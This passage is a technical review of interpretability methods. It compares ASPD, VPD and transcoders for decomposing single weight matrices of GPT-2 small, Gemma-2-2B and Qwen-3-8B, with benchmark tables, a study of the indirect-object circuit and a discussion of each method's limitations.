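This is the transcoder of Dunefsky and colleagues without its biases. Cao and colleagues conclude that a transcoder is a parameter decomposition method, and they compare ASPD with this version. This version imitates a single matrix, which is a linear map, whereas the transcoders in earlier sections imitate a whole MLP. Unlike this transcoder, ASPD can use one direction to determine when a component is on and another to determine how much it passes on. An ASPD component can also make a negative contribution, which a ReLU latent can't.

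The recasting works only because the definition is loose. VPD's components must sum to the original weights, but a transcoder's training doesn't push its latents to do so.

Guy Dar's 2026 post *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc* finds the same form inside the gated MLPs of current models. In a SwiGLU layer, a neuron with gate reading g, second reading u and write direction p contributes

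sigmoid(g) · (g u) p

The product g u p is what the neuron would contribute in a bilinear layer, and the sigmoid multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1. A SwiGLU layer can therefore be viewed as a decomposition of a bilinear layer in which each neuron is a component with its own gate. Dar proposes initializing parameter decompositions and transcoders with copies of the original neurons, plus some noise to make the copies differ, and states that none of these ideas has been tested.

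The algebra is right, but the gates would fail VPD's ablation test. With g = −5 and u = 2, the neuron contributes about −0.07 times p. Turning its gate fully on changes this to −10 times p, so the component can't be switched on harmlessly. Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoder encoders also mostly stayed at the neuron directions where they started, so the starting point may largely determine the result.

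### Results on three single matrices

Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models: W_in in the first layer of GPT-2 small, W_out in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, and O in layer 17 of Qwen-3-8B. They gave each method 24,576 components for GPT-2 and 36,864 for each of the other two models, and trained it on 2 billion tokens. Besides standard VPD, they tested a version with the internal loss added.

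The intruder test is similar to the one used to compare VPD with transcoders. A language model has to pick the odd passage out of five, so random guessing scores 0.2 on average.

The matching test measures whether what a component writes fits its own contexts. Cao and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the matrix's output and paired each component with the SAE feature it seemed to affect most. A language model then rated how similar each pair's contexts were, from 1 to 3. The score is the average rating minus the average for random pairs.

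For the editing test, they chose a target feature from that separate SAE and deleted from the weights the 1 to 50 components with the largest estimated effect on it. They then measured the share of the total change in all features that fell on the target, which they call localisation. The edit ratio is this localisation divided by the localisation from deleting the same number of randomly chosen components.

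| Measure | Model | ASPD | Recast transcoder | VPD | VPD with internal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder test | GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Matching | GPT-2 small | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Edit ratio | GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
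| | Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Localisation | GPT-2 small | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.021 |

ASPD scores far higher than VPD in every comparison, but it does not always beat the transcoder. It clearly does better in the intruder test on GPT-2 and Gemma, while on Qwen the two are level in both the intruder and matching tests. Their matching scores are also level on the other models, given 95% confidence intervals of 0.11 or more on each score. ASPD differs from a transcoder in its extra dictionary loss and separate read direction, so these additions help on some matrices and have no benefit that these tests can detect on others.

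Cao and colleagues attribute the transcoder's poor intruder score on Gemma to its encoder's input. The encoder receives input only from the neurons between W_in and W_out, which lack much of the information in the residual stream, and most of the transcoder's components end up nearly dead, active on a few unrelated tokens. Cao and colleagues expect the same problem between the value and output matrices of attention, but the Qwen transcoder takes its input from there and scored 0.60.

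The matching test is the best evidence that ASPD's labels are more than a product of its design, because the SAE it uses played no part in training. The test is still generous, because it selects each pair by an estimated effect that is larger when the component contributes strongly on the tokens where the feature is active. This favours pairs that are active in the same contexts, and the language model then rates how similar those contexts are. Comparing against pairs chosen by joint activity alone, instead of random pairs, would control for this. VPD's low scores show at least that the procedure does not produce a match for every decomposition.

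### How local the edits are

A localisation of 0.053 means that about 5% of the change fell on the target feature and 95% on others, so the edit was not very precise. But there are tens of thousands of other features, so many tiny changes can add up, and 5% is much more than one feature's equal share.

The edit ratios also exaggerate the difference between ASPD and the transcoder on Qwen. Their localisation is almost the same, at 0.053 and 0.050. Dividing these scores by the ratios implies that random edits scored about 0.008 with ASPD and 0.020 with the transcoder, so ASPD's higher ratio comes mostly from its random edits scoring lower. The ratios also differed much more than localisation when Cao and colleagues edited up to 50 features at once. On Qwen, the ratio was 11.1 for ASPD and 2.0 for the transcoder, with localisation of 0.044 and 0.039. On Gemma, the transcoder had the higher ratio,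 4.0 to 1.8, and localisation was equal.

More seriously, the test counts changes only on tokens where a target feature is active. Deleting u_c v_cᵀ from the weights changes the output on every token whose input overlaps with v_c, including tokens where the gate was off. The deletion could badly damage the output on those tokens without lowering the component's score. The test also measures only the edited matrix's output, not the effect on the model's predictions.

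### VPD outside its original setting

VPD scores close to chance on Gemma and Qwen. These results are evidence against Bushnaq and colleagues' earlier claim, in a May 2026 forum post, that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale".

They do not refute it, because the comparison changes more than model size. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 matrices of their model together, training on about 13 billion tokens. Here VPD decomposed one matrix, training on 2 billion tokens. The network that selects its components was also smaller, with five blocks of width 1,024 instead of eight of width 2,048, although the models were much larger. Cao and colleagues kept the same coefficients for VPD's own losses on all three models. Changing only one matrix in a deep network may barely change the final output, so VPD's main loss may provide little training signal. This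 is a weakness for studying a single matrix, but it does not show that VPD fails on a whole model.

Some of the gap also comes from counting very small importances. When Cao and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues recommend, VPD's intruder score on GPT-2 rose from 0.37 to 0.53, about the same as the transcoder's. The score reached only 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. Also adding the internal loss raised these to 0.38 and 0.34, so a local signal helps, but not enough to match ASPD.

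A second outside test had a similar result. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced single MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and Qwen models. Standard VPD did not preserve the model's loss well enough for them to compare circuits, so they used a version trained to reconstruct the matrix's output instead. Their own method factors a matrix into two sparse ones, giving rank-one units that each read and write only a few coordinates. It needs less than 1% of the data that the trained methods use.

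Narrowing the task can also make VPD's stricter requirements practical. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only what a model uses on chosen inputs and leave everything else in one large catch-all component per matrix. In a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small, they found 248 components for the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Swapping the write directions between two pairs of these components made the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", with almost no change on most other text. They had picked the two pairs in advance and tried no others. The training does not reward successful swaps, so this result is better evidence about read and write directions than a high intruder score.

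### Components that need not add up

ASPD has no loss that makes its components sum to the original matrix, and none that tests the output with unneeded components switched back on. StefanHex gives the example of a matrix that multiplies every input by 5, with three features v_k spaced 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is on at a time, and each component 5 v_k v_kᵀ is active only when its own feature is on, the components reproduce every output exactly. Both of ASPD's losses can then be zero, even though the components don't add up to the matrix.

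Now delete the first component from the real weights, as the editing test does. An input along v_1 gives zero, as intended. An input along v_2 gives

5 v_2 − 5 (v_1 · v_2) v_1 = 5 v_2 + 2.5 v_1

The edit has added an error half the size of the correct output to a feature it should not have changed. The localisation score would not reflect this error, since feature 1 is off on that input. The error occurs because superposition has reappeared in the weights. The labels are clean because gates keep overlapping components apart, but the actual matrix has no gates.

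Cao and colleagues left these losses out of ASPD after testing them only on the transcoder and VPD. A penalty on the sum lowered the transcoder's intruder score on Qwen from 0.60 to 0.36 but did not change its edit ratio there. Training the transcoder with random ablations brought its intruder scores on all three models down to about chance. They could not add adversarial ablations without changing the transcoder's design. The effects on VPD were mixed, and removing the ablation loss made its edits less local. They still think the ablation loss is useful because it should make components independent of one another, but adapting it to ASPD would take considerable work.

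Evidence from Vigouroux and Sharkey suggests that the work would be worthwhile. When they trained on their two prompts alone, without other text or the catch-all component, the components reproduced the right completions, but deleting any of them badly disturbed unrelated text. ASPD trains on general text, so its components are less arbitrary. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related danger from an earlier decomposition of GPT-2 small on two sentences about athletes. Training can write new computation into unused components, and a good reconstruction then reflects this added computation rather than the model's own.

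### A known circuit at the level of components

For their case studies, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small together, with 6,144 components each, or 442,368 in total. They applied the result to the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had worked out which attention heads do this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how the model identifies the indirect object. ASPD adds candidates for what each head reads and writes:

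| Head (layer.head, from 0) | What it does in this sentence | Main query and key components | What its output signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, duplicate token | The second "John" attends to the first | "John" in both | A name has been repeated |
| 4.11, previous token | "went" attends to "John" | Follows a name; names | This token follows a name |
| 5.5, induction | The second "John" attends to "went" | Names; follows a name | A name has come up before |
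| 8.6, S-inhibition | "to" attends to the second "John" | Prepositions; names and pronouns, more so when repeated | Avoid certain names |
| 9.6, name mover | "to" attends to "Mary" | Prepositions and verbs linked to people; names | A woman's name comes next |

The components also connect across layers. Those for repeated names in heads 3.0 and 5.5 are among the strongest inputs to the value components of head 8.6, whose output feeds the queries of head 9.6. When Cao and colleagues deleted a head's main query and key components from the weights, the attention described in the table weakened or disappeared. They measured how these edits changed the attention pattern, but not whether the model still answered "Mary".

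They used the known circuit to guide their search through many components, so they risked finding a plausible one for every role. Separate tests reduce that risk. In one, they fed the model 60 random tokens followed by the same tokens in a different order. Among components that read at least a quarter of their input from head 3.0, the one they had labelled "duplicate name" best distinguished the second half from the first.

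The account of the last step is incomplete. The most important value component in head 9.6 detects women's names and words for women, and Cao and colleagues found no component specific to "Mary". Gender is enough to distinguish Mary from John, but not from Anna. The same limitation appeared in the pruned circuits in weight-sparse models that worked only when two people had different genders. Cao and colleagues also did not examine sentences with three different names, which Wang and colleagues had used to test the original circuit.

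### From NBC to news in general

The second case study follows a topic through the MLP at layer 7. Residual-stream features for news organisations align with a component of W_in that is active in contexts such as NBC, ABC and Fox. The W_out component that interacts with it most strongly is active in news contexts more broadly and writes in the direction of later features for news, papers and tabloids. Cao and colleagues interpret this as a step from particular organisations to a general topic.

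They score the connection from component 1 to component 2 by

E[g_2 · g_1 (v_1 · x)] × (u_1 · v_2)

where the average is over tokens. This is the expected residual attribution of Ameisen and colleagues with weight components in place of transcoder latents. It likewise misses suppression and favours components that are on together, as any two news components would be.

The formula also ignores the nonlinearity inside an MLP. The first component writes to the neurons before the nonlinearity and the second reads them after it, but the formula multiplies the two directions directly, so a neuron that stays off still counts. The path from NBC to news is therefore a reasonable guess about which components to examine, and no intervention has confirmed it. Connections between layers have a milder version of this problem because the formula leaves out LayerNorm.

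### Faults inherited from the dictionary

ASPD has one component for each feature in its dictionary, and the researcher chooses the dictionary's size. If a larger dictionary splits one feature into five, the matrix gets five gated components instead of one, whether or not the weights treat the five cases differently. Cao and colleagues may have seen this in GPT-2, where many components respond to a token after a name but only a few matter for the circuit. They say the cause could be feature splitting or differences between the components that they have not yet recognised.

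In principle, the weights could be used to correct the dictionary. Cao and colleagues assume that if a matrix does not use a feature, the component for that feature will end up with a small norm. If this holds, the norm would be a useful check on every label. It would still not detect splitting, because a matrix that multiplies everything by 5 uses every feature.

Pairing each feature with one component can also force the dictionary to duplicate a feature. A rank-one component can write in only one direction, so if a matrix turns a feature into two separate pieces of information whose proportions vary, the dictionary needs two latents for that feature. Lindsey and colleagues avoid this limit in their MOLTs by gating matrices of higher rank.

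The GPT-2 decomposition also has fewer distinct labels than components. To save computation, the query, key and value matrices of each layer share one encoder, and the attention output matrix and the two MLP matrices share another. Components with the same number in matrices that share an encoder are on for exactly the same tokens, so the 442,368 components have only 147,456 different gates. For example, component 1178 responds to "John" in the query, key and value matrices. Only the read and write directions show how these three uses differ, because all three have the same label.

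Cao and colleagues did not vary the dictionary size or the random seed. ASPD trains its encoder partly as an SAE, so its features may change with the seed, as Paulo and Belrose found for SAEs. Two runs might then divide the same matrix along different features, and the labels from both could still do well in an intruder test.
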